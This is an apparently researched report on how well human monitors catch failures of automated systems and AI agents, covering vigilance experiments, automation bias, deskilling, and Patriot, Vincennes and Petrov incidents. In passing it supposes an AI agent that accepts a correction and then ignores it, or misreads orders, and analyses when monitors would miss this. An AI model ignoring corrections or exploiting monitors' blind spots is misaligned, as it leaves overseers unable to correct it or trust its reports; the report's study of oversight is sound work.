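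In both studies, participants had to catch several failures every session. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman tested conditions closer to real automation, with only one failure in a half-hour session. People doing several tasks were more likely to miss the failure if it came late in the session.

Human misses can be hard to see in a system's overall results. If the automation catches 14 of 16 malfunctions and the human catches one of the other two, together they catch 15, or 94%, even though the human missed half of the malfunctions that the automation didn't catch. A commander who looks only at how often missions succeed would learn little about how well people are monitoring the system.

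Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that both experts and novices became complacent when manual tasks competed with the automated one for attention. Simple practice did not overcome this complacency. They found a similar pattern in automation bias, which includes missing a problem because a decision aid did not flag it and following the aid's advice when it is wrong. Training and instructions did not prevent this bias, and it affected teams as well as individuals.

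### When looking rarely makes sense

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise machines, objected to calling people complacent just because they missed a failure. Someone with several tasks cannot watch everything all the time, and it makes sense to look less often at whatever rarely goes wrong. They argued that a researcher must first work out how often a person should look, and that only someone who looks less often than that is complacent.

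A simple model shows why the best schedule may leave long gaps. Suppose that each look costs *c*, faults start at an average rate of λ per minute, and an undetected fault costs *h* per minute until somebody finds it. If the monitor looks every *T* minutes, a fault waits *T*/2 minutes on average. The total cost per minute is *c*/*T* + λ*hT*/2, which is lowest when

*T* = √(2*c*/λ*h*).

Suppose each check takes one minute from other work, a fault starts once every ten hours on average, and each minute of an undetected fault does as much harm as losing three minutes of other work. The best interval between checks is then 20 minutes. If faults become a quarter as common, the best interval doubles to 40 minutes.

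Suppose a fault is visible for only 10 minutes and then leaves no trace. A monitor who looks every 40 minutes will have a chance to see, on average, at most a quarter of such faults. If the monitor recognises only four in five of the faults that are visible during a look, they will catch at most a fifth of all the faults. Paying closer attention during each look can't raise that share above a quarter. Catching more would require looking more often or making the faults stay visible for longer.

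This objection partly applies to the flight-simulator experiments. Parasuraman and colleagues told participants to focus on the joystick and fuel tasks because the gauges were automated, but also to supervise the automation and catch whatever it missed. A participant who focused on the joystick and fuel tasks was bound to miss some ten-second failures.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best way to divide attention in a simulation of this kind and compares it with data from an earlier experiment. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, but they became more efficient over time, the opposite of what one would expect from growing complacency. In this model, unlike in the simple formula above, the best strategy was the same at every level of reliability, so how well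 a person is judged to monitor can depend on how the researcher sets up the costs.

Moray and Inagaki's argument is a better defence of the monitor than of the monitoring arrangement. If the best possible schedule of checks catches a quarter of the faults, the organisation still misses the other three-quarters, and blaming the monitor won't change that. Setting the schedule also requires knowing how often faults occur. When control is degrading, faults become more frequent, so the interval between checks that suited the agent last month may be much too long today. The monitor can discover this only by checking, but checks less often because the agent used to be reliable.

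### When a system gets slowly worse

Few experiments have tested automation that gradually becomes less reliable, although they would be the closest laboratory match to control degradation. In the flight simulator, the alternating system's reliability changed in large, sudden steps. The gradual faults in Bainbridge's field, such as ice building up on an aircraft, develop over seconds or minutes and usually push some reading away from its normal value. Falling reliability need not change any reading, since the failures may look the same as before and only become more frequent.

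Another experiment in the 1992 report hints at how often people notice when automation keeps running but does its job less well. Parasuraman and colleagues automated one of three tasks at a time and built in small flaws. The automated joystick control sometimes let the target drift slowly off centre, the automated gauge monitoring sometimes reacted late, and the automated fuel management sometimes turned off a pump late. Participants reported noticing 50% of the drifts, 40% of the late reactions and 25% of the late pump changes. These figures are rough, because only six people supervised each task and the researchers avoided asking about the flaws after every block so that people would not start looking for them.

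*Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies of simple signals in which people who began with rare signals continued to detect fewer than people who began with frequent ones, even when both groups later faced the same rate. If that applies to automation, a long reliable period would leave monitors worse at catching failures even after failures became common. Bergum and Lehr found no such effect when they moved trainees from 6 signals an hour to 24, so it may depend on the task.

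Even a perfectly attentive monitor would struggle to notice a small decline by counting errors. If an agent that used to get 95% of its steps right now gets 90% right, the monitor should expect two errors in a sample of 20 steps instead of one. But an unchanged agent would make two or more errors in about 26% of such samples by chance. To detect the decline, the monitor needs a larger sample and a written tally, and has to recognise each error.

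### What has been tried against inattention

Telling people to pay attention does not work well. Mackworth gave some participants a second display that showed an aircraft entering a supposed danger zone, and warned them to expect more signals at that time. Their detection did not improve.

In research for the US Army, Bergum and Lehr tried a range of other remedies on about 600 inexperienced National Guard trainees. In most of the 14 experiments, a trainee sat in a soundproof booth and watched a ring of 20 red lamps that flashed one after another. The signal to detect was a lamp that failed to flash.

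| Remedy | What the experimenters did | Effect on detection |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | Ten-minute breaks between half-hour watches | Stayed almost constant, and significantly better than without breaks |
| Shared watch | Two people watched together and could discuss signals | Stayed high for 90 minutes |
| Company | Two people sat together but could not discuss signals | No significant improvement |
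| Supervision | An officer or sergeant visited about four times in 135 minutes and pointed out misses | Significantly better, but still declined |
| Pay | Trainees earned 20 cents for each detection and lost 20 cents for each miss | Better for the first 20 minutes only |
| Feedback | Lights showed whether the trainee had caught or missed each signal | No significant improvement |
| Planted signals | Up to 12 extra signals an hour, clearly different from the real ones | No improvement |

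But in a later session without pay, the trainees who had earned money did worse than those who had never been paid. The result for feedback was weaker than in other research, including Mackworth's, where telling people how they were doing reduced the decrement.

A second monitor helped mainly because either person could report a signal for both, but the two may not be fully independent. When Bergum and Lehr paired people at random and scored them separately, partners' scores were strongly correlated, at 0.71 in one experiment and 0.77 in another. The experimenters ruled out cheating and suspected that partners influenced each other socially, but could not tell from their data whether this came from competition or from the stimulation of conversation. Two people in the same room may therefore catch fewer faults than their separate abilities would suggest, because an inattentive partner could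 make the other less attentive.

Rest is the most straightforward remedy in the table, and Mackworth also found a full recovery after a half-hour break. But if an agent runs for a day, either someone else must take over the watch while its monitor rests or the agent must pause.

In the flight-simulator studies, people caught more failures when the automation's reliability kept changing. Few organisations would deliberately make a military system less reliable half the time to keep its operator alert, and Bainbridge had already rejected adding failures for that purpose. A better way to add variety is to return the task to the human at intervals, though this requires a task that a person can still do by hand. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, found that this improved people's monitoring of the automation, both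 when a model set in advance determined the timing and when the timing depended on the person's performance. The earlier simulator work had found no lasting loss of performance when people resumed a task after ten minutes of automation.

Another option is to plant failures. Airport security systems insert pictures of false weapons into X-ray images of real luggage so that screeners have something to find. Bergum and Lehr's planted signals did not help, but trainees could tell them apart from real ones and so learned nothing about how often a real signal might come. Planted failures therefore have to look like real ones.

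Realistic tests might work by making people expect failures more. In a 1969 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, Baddeley and Colquhoun varied the share of images containing a target from 2% to 36%. People detected a larger proportion of targets when targets were more common, but they also raised more false alarms. An organisation that plants failures should therefore expect its monitors to interrupt healthy systems more often. But it can also count how many planted failures the monitors missed, which it can't do with silent failures because it doesn't know how many there were.

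## Does lack of practice make a monitor slower to notice and take over?

Planted failures can show how many errors a monitor misses, but not why. Sometimes the monitor looks straight at an error and sees nothing wrong. Suppose an agent reports that a burst of data leaving a headquarters at 2 a.m. is a routine backup. An analyst who has sorted such traffic by hand for years may see that the burst is far too large. A colleague who has only ever read the agent's reports doesn't know what a real backup looks like, so the explanation seems plausible to them even though they are paying attention.

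Lack of practice can affect how well a monitor notices problems as well as how well they take over, as in Bainbridge's control rooms. A monitor who is out of the loop has lost track of the system's current state because they were watching it instead of controlling it, and a good briefing may fix that in minutes. Deskilling means losing the skill or never acquiring it, and it takes much longer to fix.

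### Where the time goes

To respond to an error, a monitor has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and act. This prevents the harm only if the monitor finishes before the agent's action becomes irreversible.

Suppose a network-defence agent wrongly concludes that a supply unit's servers are infected and starts erasing them. For the first 20 minutes an operator can still restore everything from a backup, but then the agent erases the backup too. The monitor reads the agent's log every 10 minutes, so on average the mistake waits 5 minutes for the next look. A practised monitor recognises it then. A monitor who is out of practice takes it for a normal clean-up and recognises the mistake only at the following look. With made-up times for the other steps, the average response looks like this:

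| Step | Practised monitor | Monitor out of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Understanding | 4 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Deciding | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Acting | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Total | 13 minutes | 27 minutes |

The practised monitor always saves the backup because the total is at most 18 minutes, even with the longest wait, while the other monitor's total is at least 22 minutes, which is always too late.

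Now suppose the out-of-practice monitor recognises the mistake at the first look half the time. Understanding, deciding and acting still take 12 minutes, so the first look must come within 8 minutes of the mistake, which it does 80% of the time. The monitor therefore saves the backup in half of those cases, or 40% of the time. Recognising the mistake one look earlier saves ten minutes, while a faster stop button would save a minute at most.

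### Losing track of the system

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses the engineer Mica Endsley's definition of situation awareness, which is perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean and projecting what will happen next. In the example above, a monitor might see servers going offline without understanding why, or understand why without foreseeing that the backup is next. The report cites 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance, but that count leaves out any studies that looked for the link and didn't find it.

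In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested how automating part of a task affects people's awareness. Participants worked on a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice in place of a human specialist. Endsley and Kiris varied how much control participants kept, and then the system failed. Participants with low awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much control participants had kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost.

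Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone who is given a recommended route can accept it without comparing the alternatives, as they would have to if they chose the route themselves. This fits Bainbridge's view that operators build their picture of a process by controlling it. But Endsley and Kiris measured decision time after the system had failed, so their result is better evidence about taking over than about noticing.

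### Does more automation make failures worse?

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted one system as more automated than another if it did more of a given kind of work, or if it chose and carried out actions instead of only gathering and analysing information. They calculated a rank correlation for each experiment, which is +1 if a measure always rises with more automation and −1 if it always falls.

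| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation generally helped while the automation worked and hurt when it failed. Wickens and his colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. Endsley and Kiris's experiment was one of the clearest cases. The level of automation correlated at −0.84 with both awareness and performance after the failure.

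These correlations show how consistent the pattern was, but not how large the losses were. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the team ranked conditions by whether they differed significantly. A correlation of −0.34 could reflect a delay of half a second or 30 seconds.

The meta-analysis also provides less evidence on noticing than it may seem to. The automation broke down completely and people had to go back to doing the task by hand, so the breakdown row of the table is mostly about takeover. The evidence on noticing is in the awareness row, because the team counted missing an automation error or following wrong advice as a loss of awareness. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, stayed the same in four and rose in two.

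The losses seemed worst when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. In the six experiments that made this change, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. The second correlation is strong, but it comes from the only two experiments that measured performance after a breakdown, both run by members of the meta-analysis team.

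A weapons simulation gives some independent support. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) compared full automation with a version in which the computer found and identified the target but the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they made the release decision. Approving each strike may therefore help keep a person alert, apart from its legal and moral purpose. It wouldn't necessarily help them notice that the computer had misidentified a target, since the computer still handled identification alone.

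### The challenge from the control room

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear plants, doubt that the lumberjack effect applies to professionals doing complex work. Their 2018 paper, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments had used anyone other than students, and found little sign of the trade-off in those four. However, only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, had measured performance after a breakdown. It found no effect, but a single null result is weak evidence either way.

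*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment with eight licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear plant. Each crew carried out realistic procedures with the help of a computer system at four levels of automation, from fully manual upwards. In every scenario a pressure relief valve stuck open, and the crew had to close a second valve to stop the loss of coolant. More automation made no significant difference to workload or to how well crews handled the failure, and situation awareness rose with automation.

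Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation) that the study hadn't properly tested the lumberjack effect, because the valve broke but the computer system guiding the crew kept working. A working system that helps people manage faults might well make them better at it. A proper test would have required the system to disappear or give wrong advice.

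They also objected to the measure of awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been. Wickens and colleagues noted that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. They added that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference, that the experiment had no measure of routine performance for comparison, and that the operators had reported more out-of-the-loop problems at higher levels of automation.

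In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion. They added data from two more scenarios, which gave them a better chance of detecting an effect, and again found that automation had no significant effect on response time or task performance. The added data answers the objection about numbers fairly well, but not the objection about what failed.

Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what counts as an automation failure. An agent that works correctly but relies on a faulty sensor is like the computer system in the nuclear simulator. An agent that misreads an order or absorbs a correction has itself failed, and its reports may also be wrong. Jamieson and Skraaning's result gives little reassurance about that case, because the system guiding their crews always worked.

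The two sides also disagree about how far results from students apply to experts. Students in these experiments typically learned the task in a few hours, while licensed operators understand their plant whether or not a computer is guiding them. If that knowledge protected the crews, there is reason to worry about monitors who are losing theirs.

### Watching the road and still crashing

Some of the clearest evidence that seeing a problem isn't enough to prevent an accident comes from drivers supervising automated cars. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and Tivesten, 2018) describes test-track experiments in which drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes. The vehicle in front then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag that the automation would not avoid. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

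The drivers knew the automation had limits and that they were responsible for supervising it. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Victor and Tivesten concluded that the drivers who crashed had not understood that they needed to act. Those drivers apparently expected the car to deal with the object, as it had dealt with everything else.

An eye-tracking camera would have classified these drivers as attentive. Similarly, someone monitoring a military agent might read every line of its log and still assume that the agent has a good reason for an odd step, especially if earlier odd steps turned out well.

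*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) found a similar gap in a driving simulator. Level 2 cars steer and control their own speed, but the driver must supervise them. Automation had no consistent effect on how soon drivers first looked at a hazard. Most drivers acted early when driving by hand, but supervising drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later and so had less time left before a collision. The delay seems to have come between seeing the hazard and acting on it.

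It may be possible to identify vulnerable monitors before anything goes wrong. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) used data from 54 of the test-track drivers to build an algorithm for predicting who would crash, and linked three patterns of behaviour earlier in the drive to whether a driver crashed. But an algorithm built on one set of experiments might not work for other people, let alone other jobs.

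Drivers did much better when the car warned them. *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) reports four experiments on test tracks and public roads, in cars that simulated automation. When the car asked the driver to take over before the same kind of obstacle appeared, nobody crashed. Everyone who experienced this form of automation responded to the request, even though the car had been fully responsible for driving and they had been free to do other things.

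Pipkorn did not find the severe delays that researchers had seen in driving simulators. Simulators may overstate the delays, although differences in what the automation could do may also explain the gap. For up to 15 seconds after the request to take over, drivers still looked at the road ahead less than they would have in manual driving, partly because they were looking at the instruments. A driver can therefore be holding the wheel before regaining a full picture of the traffic.

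The comparison suggests that people can take over fairly well after a period of passivity if they are warned clearly and early enough. But a car can give that warning only if it detects that it is reaching its limits, and if it fails without warning, the monitor is in the same position as the drivers who crashed.

These experiments also involved much shorter watches than an agent's monitor might face, since half an hour is a long session for a driving experiment and a mission can last a day. Drivers could see the whole problem through the windscreen, and most had years of practice at driving by hand. Someone taking over from an agent might first have to work out what it had done over several hours, so 15 seconds is a poor guide to how long they would need.

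The National Academies are blunter about people on the loop, who supervise AI that may work too fast, or with too much data, for anyone to manage by hand. They write that these people are not expected to be able to step in before an error occurs. Afterwards, they may still be able to switch the automation off or change how it behaves, which could limit the damage from a run of errors but wouldn't help if the first error were irreversible.

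### Skills lost and skills never learned

Drivers don't forget how to drive after supervising a car for half an hour. Deskilling develops over months or years, which makes it harder to study. Some of the most direct evidence comes from doctors who use AI to look for growths in the bowel. It is relevant to monitoring because these doctors also have to detect problems, and a doctor who loses that skill may not realise what they are missing.

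*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish endoscopy centres. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after.

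That is a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth in relative terms. When the researchers adjusted for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower after AI was introduced.

The study doesn't prove that AI caused the decline. Budzyń and colleagues did not assign doctors or patients to groups at random, so the mix of patients who had procedures without AI may have changed once AI was available. The season or some other trend could also have contributed, and three months is too short to show whether the decline would continue or reverse. The review found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in this study.

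Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may still have known what an adenoma looks like but searched less carefully without AI because they were used to a computer pointing out growths. Such a change in habit could appear within weeks and might be easy to reverse. Patients examined without AI would be worse off either way, but an organisation trying to fix the problem would need to know whether the doctors had lost skill or changed their habits.

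The Polish doctors had learned the skill before AI arrived. Bainbridge worried more about later operators who would never control a plant by hand. To test that concern, researchers have to compare people who trained with automation with people who trained without it, because someone who never had a skill shows no decline.

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had trained with AI detection with doctors who had trained conventionally. The AI-trained group later scored better on measures of colonoscopy quality, the opposite of what Bainbridge feared. They may have learned from the AI drawing their attention to growths they would have overlooked. But the study looked back at the records of only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could easily have produced the result.

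When AI marks a growth on the screen during a colonoscopy, the trainee still has to steer the instrument, examine the spot and decide what it is. An agent that does a whole job gives trainees much less to learn from. If agents like Task Force Lexington's take over the routine work that junior staff used to learn on, future monitors may never have done the job they are checking. The colonoscopy results don't show how well such people would detect an agent's mistakes.

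A monitor who has lost a skill may remember that the task used to look different, and a refresher course may restore some of the skill. A monitor who never learned the task can only compare the agent's present output with its past output, which won't reveal a mistake the agent has made from the start.

### What helps

Flight-simulator research on returning tasks to people at intervals gives some support to regular manual work. But it shows a benefit for attention over a few sessions, which is different from preserving skill over years.

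The Polish study suggests that some manual work may not be enough to maintain skill. After AI became available, the 19 doctors still performed 648 procedures without it in three months, or about 34 each. If the decline was real, it happened despite this practice. The doctors may have needed more unaided work, or feedback on what they had missed.

A unit could have the people monitoring an AI agent do a small sample of its tasks themselves before seeing its answers. This would give them practice and an independent result to compare with the agent's. The idea extends the research on manual work but is not a tested remedy, and it would be feasible only for tasks a person can finish in a reasonable time.

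Simulator practice lets people face dangerous failures safely, but repeating a failure doesn't guarantee that they will learn from it. In Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment, crews repeatedly faced a stuck relief valve, both within and across scenarios. The right response each time was to close the second valve. Some crews worked this out, others tried less useful approaches, and some could not solve the problem. The experiment was not a training course, so crews might have done better if an instructor had explained the fault afterwards.

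Training that includes automation failures looks more promising than warnings about them. People often miss an automated system's first failure but become better at detecting later ones, whereas the test-track drivers heard about their car's limits and more than a quarter still crashed. None of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis included failures in participants' training, so the trade-off might be smaller among people who have had such training. A monitor who has watched an agent accept a correction and then ignore it may be quicker to suspect it next time than one who has only read that it can happen.

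Part of the improvement after a first failure may come from greater suspicion, which could fade after a long period without problems. If it did, trainers would have to repeat the exercise. They would also have to vary it, because a monitor who has practised only on agents that ignore corrections may not recognise one that has misunderstood the order.

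## What has happened when military operators supervised automated systems?

In March 2003, a US Army crew operating a Patriot battery in Kuwait met a failure that their training had not prepared them for. A Patriot battery combines radar, computers and launchers to shoot down missiles and aircraft. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who began studying Patriot in the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Army came to rely on automatic mode after the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to work through every step of the response. The Army asked his laboratory to find out what had gone wrong with its Patriot crews in 2003.

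### The Tornado

Early on 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF inquiry, their radar screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming directly towards them. Patriot screens display the computer's conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review, so an operator sees those conclusions more readily than the evidence for them.

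The battery's crew did check the aircraft's identity by sending an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The Tornado didn't answer because its IFF equipment had a fault that the aircrew didn't know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Battalion headquarters had a wider picture of the airspace, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

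The missing IFF reply was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the computer already counted the lack of a reply when it classified a track as a hostile missile. The crew were partly repeating a test the computer had run. The computer's criteria were also very broad, because programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than the ones Iraq was known to have.

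The RAF inquiry estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may cover different parts of the same event, but both leave little time to consult anyone.

The Tornado would probably have survived if the Patriot crew had waited, because the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and the rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. The crew fired, killing both people aboard the Tornado.

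These operators noticed the track and acted promptly. They misunderstood what it was, and had very little information that could have corrected the computer.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a further check before any launch. They ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby while the rest of the system stayed in automatic mode, so a battery could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

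In early April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at a battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor, which carries its own seeker, searched for the nonexistent missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed the pilot.

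The new safeguard had changed what an ordinary order did. The director misunderstood the system's state when giving the order, which is close to the state divergence that Sahoo expects with AI agents. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the director had not aborted the missile in flight, which would make this a failure to act as well. Hawley thinks the reprimand was unwarranted and that the board judged the case in hindsight. He doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had hit an F/A-18.

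Patriot classified tracks by fixed rules and made no plans of its own, so it was not an agent in the modern sense. A human monitor could in principle have learned exactly what the order "ready" would do in each mode. If an agent replans, the same order may have different effects from one hour to the next.

### Why crews trusted the system

Patriot had performed well against its intended targets. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles threatening the areas they defended. It counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

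Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged. Because sorties so outnumbered missiles, a system that very rarely mistakes an aircraft for a missile can still raise false alarms often. If it made that mistake on one sortie in 20,000, it would produce about two false alarms alongside nine real ones. A crew that believed every alarm would be right nine times out of eleven, so experience would give them little reason to doubt the next one.

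During the war, US Patriot units fired in eleven engagements, and two of these, about 18%, hit friendly aircraft. The public inquiries do not count the false tracks that crews rejected, so this percentage can't measure how often operators caught the computer's mistakes.

The Defense Science Board blamed several things besides the operators. The encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. The Board also found that Patriot's largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for skies full of friendly aircraft.

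Training had made matters worse. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers who controlled Patriot fire had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft "have atrophied". This resembles Bainbridge's concern about lost skill, although the Army caused the loss partly by narrowing what crews practised, not only by automating the work.

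According to Hawley, the Army's board of inquiry criticised training that consisted of "rote drills" and thought Patriot too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Operational tests before the war had shown that the system misclassified tracks, but operator training never covered this. Crews therefore had to supervise the computer without knowing which mistakes to look for.

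Hawley had warned about these dangers in a 1992 working paper. A senior member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war. Hawley has an interest in being right, but the RAF inquiry and the Defense Science Board independently reached similar conclusions about trust and training. Hawley thinks specialists can predict the kinds of errors people will make with automation, but not when or how often they will make them.

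### What the Army changed, and what Hawley concluded

The Air Force first responded to the F/A-18's loss by taking away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission, so in Hawley's view this effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more ballistic missiles came, and Patriot did not fire again.

In a December 2004 statement, the U.S. Army listed changes to hardware, software and tactics. The Army also added oversight of firing decisions. It began to include incidents like those of 2003 in training and to teach operators how to question the system's classification of a track. Most importantly, according to Hawley, the Army accepted that the system is not always right.

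In 2006 the Army tested new software together with a fire coordination centre, which was meant to give more people a fuller picture before anyone fired. Hawley's team helped evaluate the test and found that simulated friendly-fire incidents were still "all-too-frequent". The crews' training before the test had gone badly, so the result doesn't show how well the new arrangement would work with well-prepared crews.

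By 2017 Hawley had become more pessimistic. Similar incidents still occurred in tests of Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the script. Training was not much longer, and the Army still reassigned operators before they became proficient. He wrote that people claim such a system is under human control even when there is little more than "a warm body" at the controls, and that with an inadequately trained crew the system is in effect fully automatic. He was no longer sure what adequate training would be, and thought it might be too much to expect anyone to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

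This is one insider's judgement, and he gives no error rates from the later tests. He still supports highly automated defence when many missiles arrive at once, because operators who insist on checking each one could be overwhelmed. He wants crews to face difficult cases before a war so that they learn from experience when to trust the system and when to check it more closely.

### USS Vincennes: correct data, wrong reading

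On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's crew had largely correct data, unlike the Patriot crew, whose screen showed a missile where there was an aircraft.

The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's reports with data recorded by Aegis, the ship's automated combat system. The data showed an airliner climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, and one of them associated it with a code used by Iranian F-14 fighters. The captain had less than four minutes to decide whether it was a threat. The investigators concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led crew members to distort what they saw.

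Everybody involved had noticed the aircraft, so the error was in understanding it, and the captain acted on that error. Aegis tracked the aircraft and displayed information, but people interpreted it and decided to fire, so Aegis was not an agent.

The system's design still mattered, because the display gave altitude as a number without showing whether it was rising or falling, so an operator under attack had to compare one reading with the next. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the shootdown as one of four military cases to argue that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to accidents. On this view, calling the data correct overstates how well the system performed, because the crew needed the trend and had to work it out themselves.

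A better-informed battalion headquarters might have saved the Tornado, but more information might not have helped the crew of the Vincennes, who were already misreading what they had. The monitor of an AI agent could have the same problem as that crew, since correction absorption also becomes visible only when someone makes a comparison.

### Stanislav Petrov: rejecting a false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite system Oko reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* that tension was already high because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier and feared retaliation.

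Petrov had reasons to doubt the warning that did not come from the satellites. He expected a real American first strike to involve many missiles, not five. He knew the warning system was new and didn't fully trust it. He also contacted the operators of ground-based radars, who saw nothing, though the radars should have detected real missiles once they rose above the horizon. He told his superiors the system was malfunctioning. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

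Petrov noticed the alarm, understood that it might be false and acted on that judgement. But he later put the chance of a real attack at about even, so he was deciding under great uncertainty. Oko was a warning system that made no plans, so the case is a better guide to rejecting a machine's conclusion than to supervising an agent.

The radar was valuable because it observed the same event by different means, so a fault in the satellites could not also disable the radar. Petrov's knowledge of nuclear strategy was also independent of the warning system. By contrast, the Tornado's broken IFF equipment caused both the Patriot computer and the crew checking it to misidentify the aircraft. Someone whose only source of information about a mission is the agent running it has neither a separate sensor nor independent knowledge to check the agent against.

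Like Strauch's accident cases, these episodes can't show how often monitors catch errors. Accidents lead to inquiries, but there may be no public record of a Patriot operator who rechecks a false track and holds fire. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with Patriot in 1991, which suggest that some errors ended harmlessly, although they don't show whether people or luck prevented the harm.

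### Too little to do, and too much

Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's investigation, described a Patriot operator's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Mary Cummings and colleagues studied this kind of boredom in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013). Volunteers spent four hours supervising several simulated unmanned vehicles that mostly planned their own work. The simulation needed their input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the group.

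Participants were distracted for almost half of the four-hour session, and they became less able to keep their attention on the task as it went on. The best performer paid at least partial attention to the simulation for most of the session. The runner-up was distracted for almost a third of it but scored only 1% lower, and switched back to the vehicles at regular intervals to catch up. Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time.

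This supports Moray and Inagaki's argument that sensible monitors need not watch continuously. Regular checks worked here because the system sometimes prompted participants for help and tasks could usually wait a little. The score measured overall mission performance, so it doesn't show how many silent failures participants would have caught. The vehicles' scheduling software made and revised plans, so it was closer to a modern agent than Patriot was, but it worked within narrow rules and didn't interpret orders in ordinary language. Distraction made participants more likely to miss problems, though evidently not certain to.

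Supervising a swarm creates the opposite problem. *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), by Julie Adams and colleagues, examines exercises that the US military research agency DARPA ran at Army urban training sites. One commander directed a mixed swarm of air and ground robots by assigning tactics to groups rather than steering each robot. The researchers estimated the commander's workload from objective measurements and the commander's own ratings.

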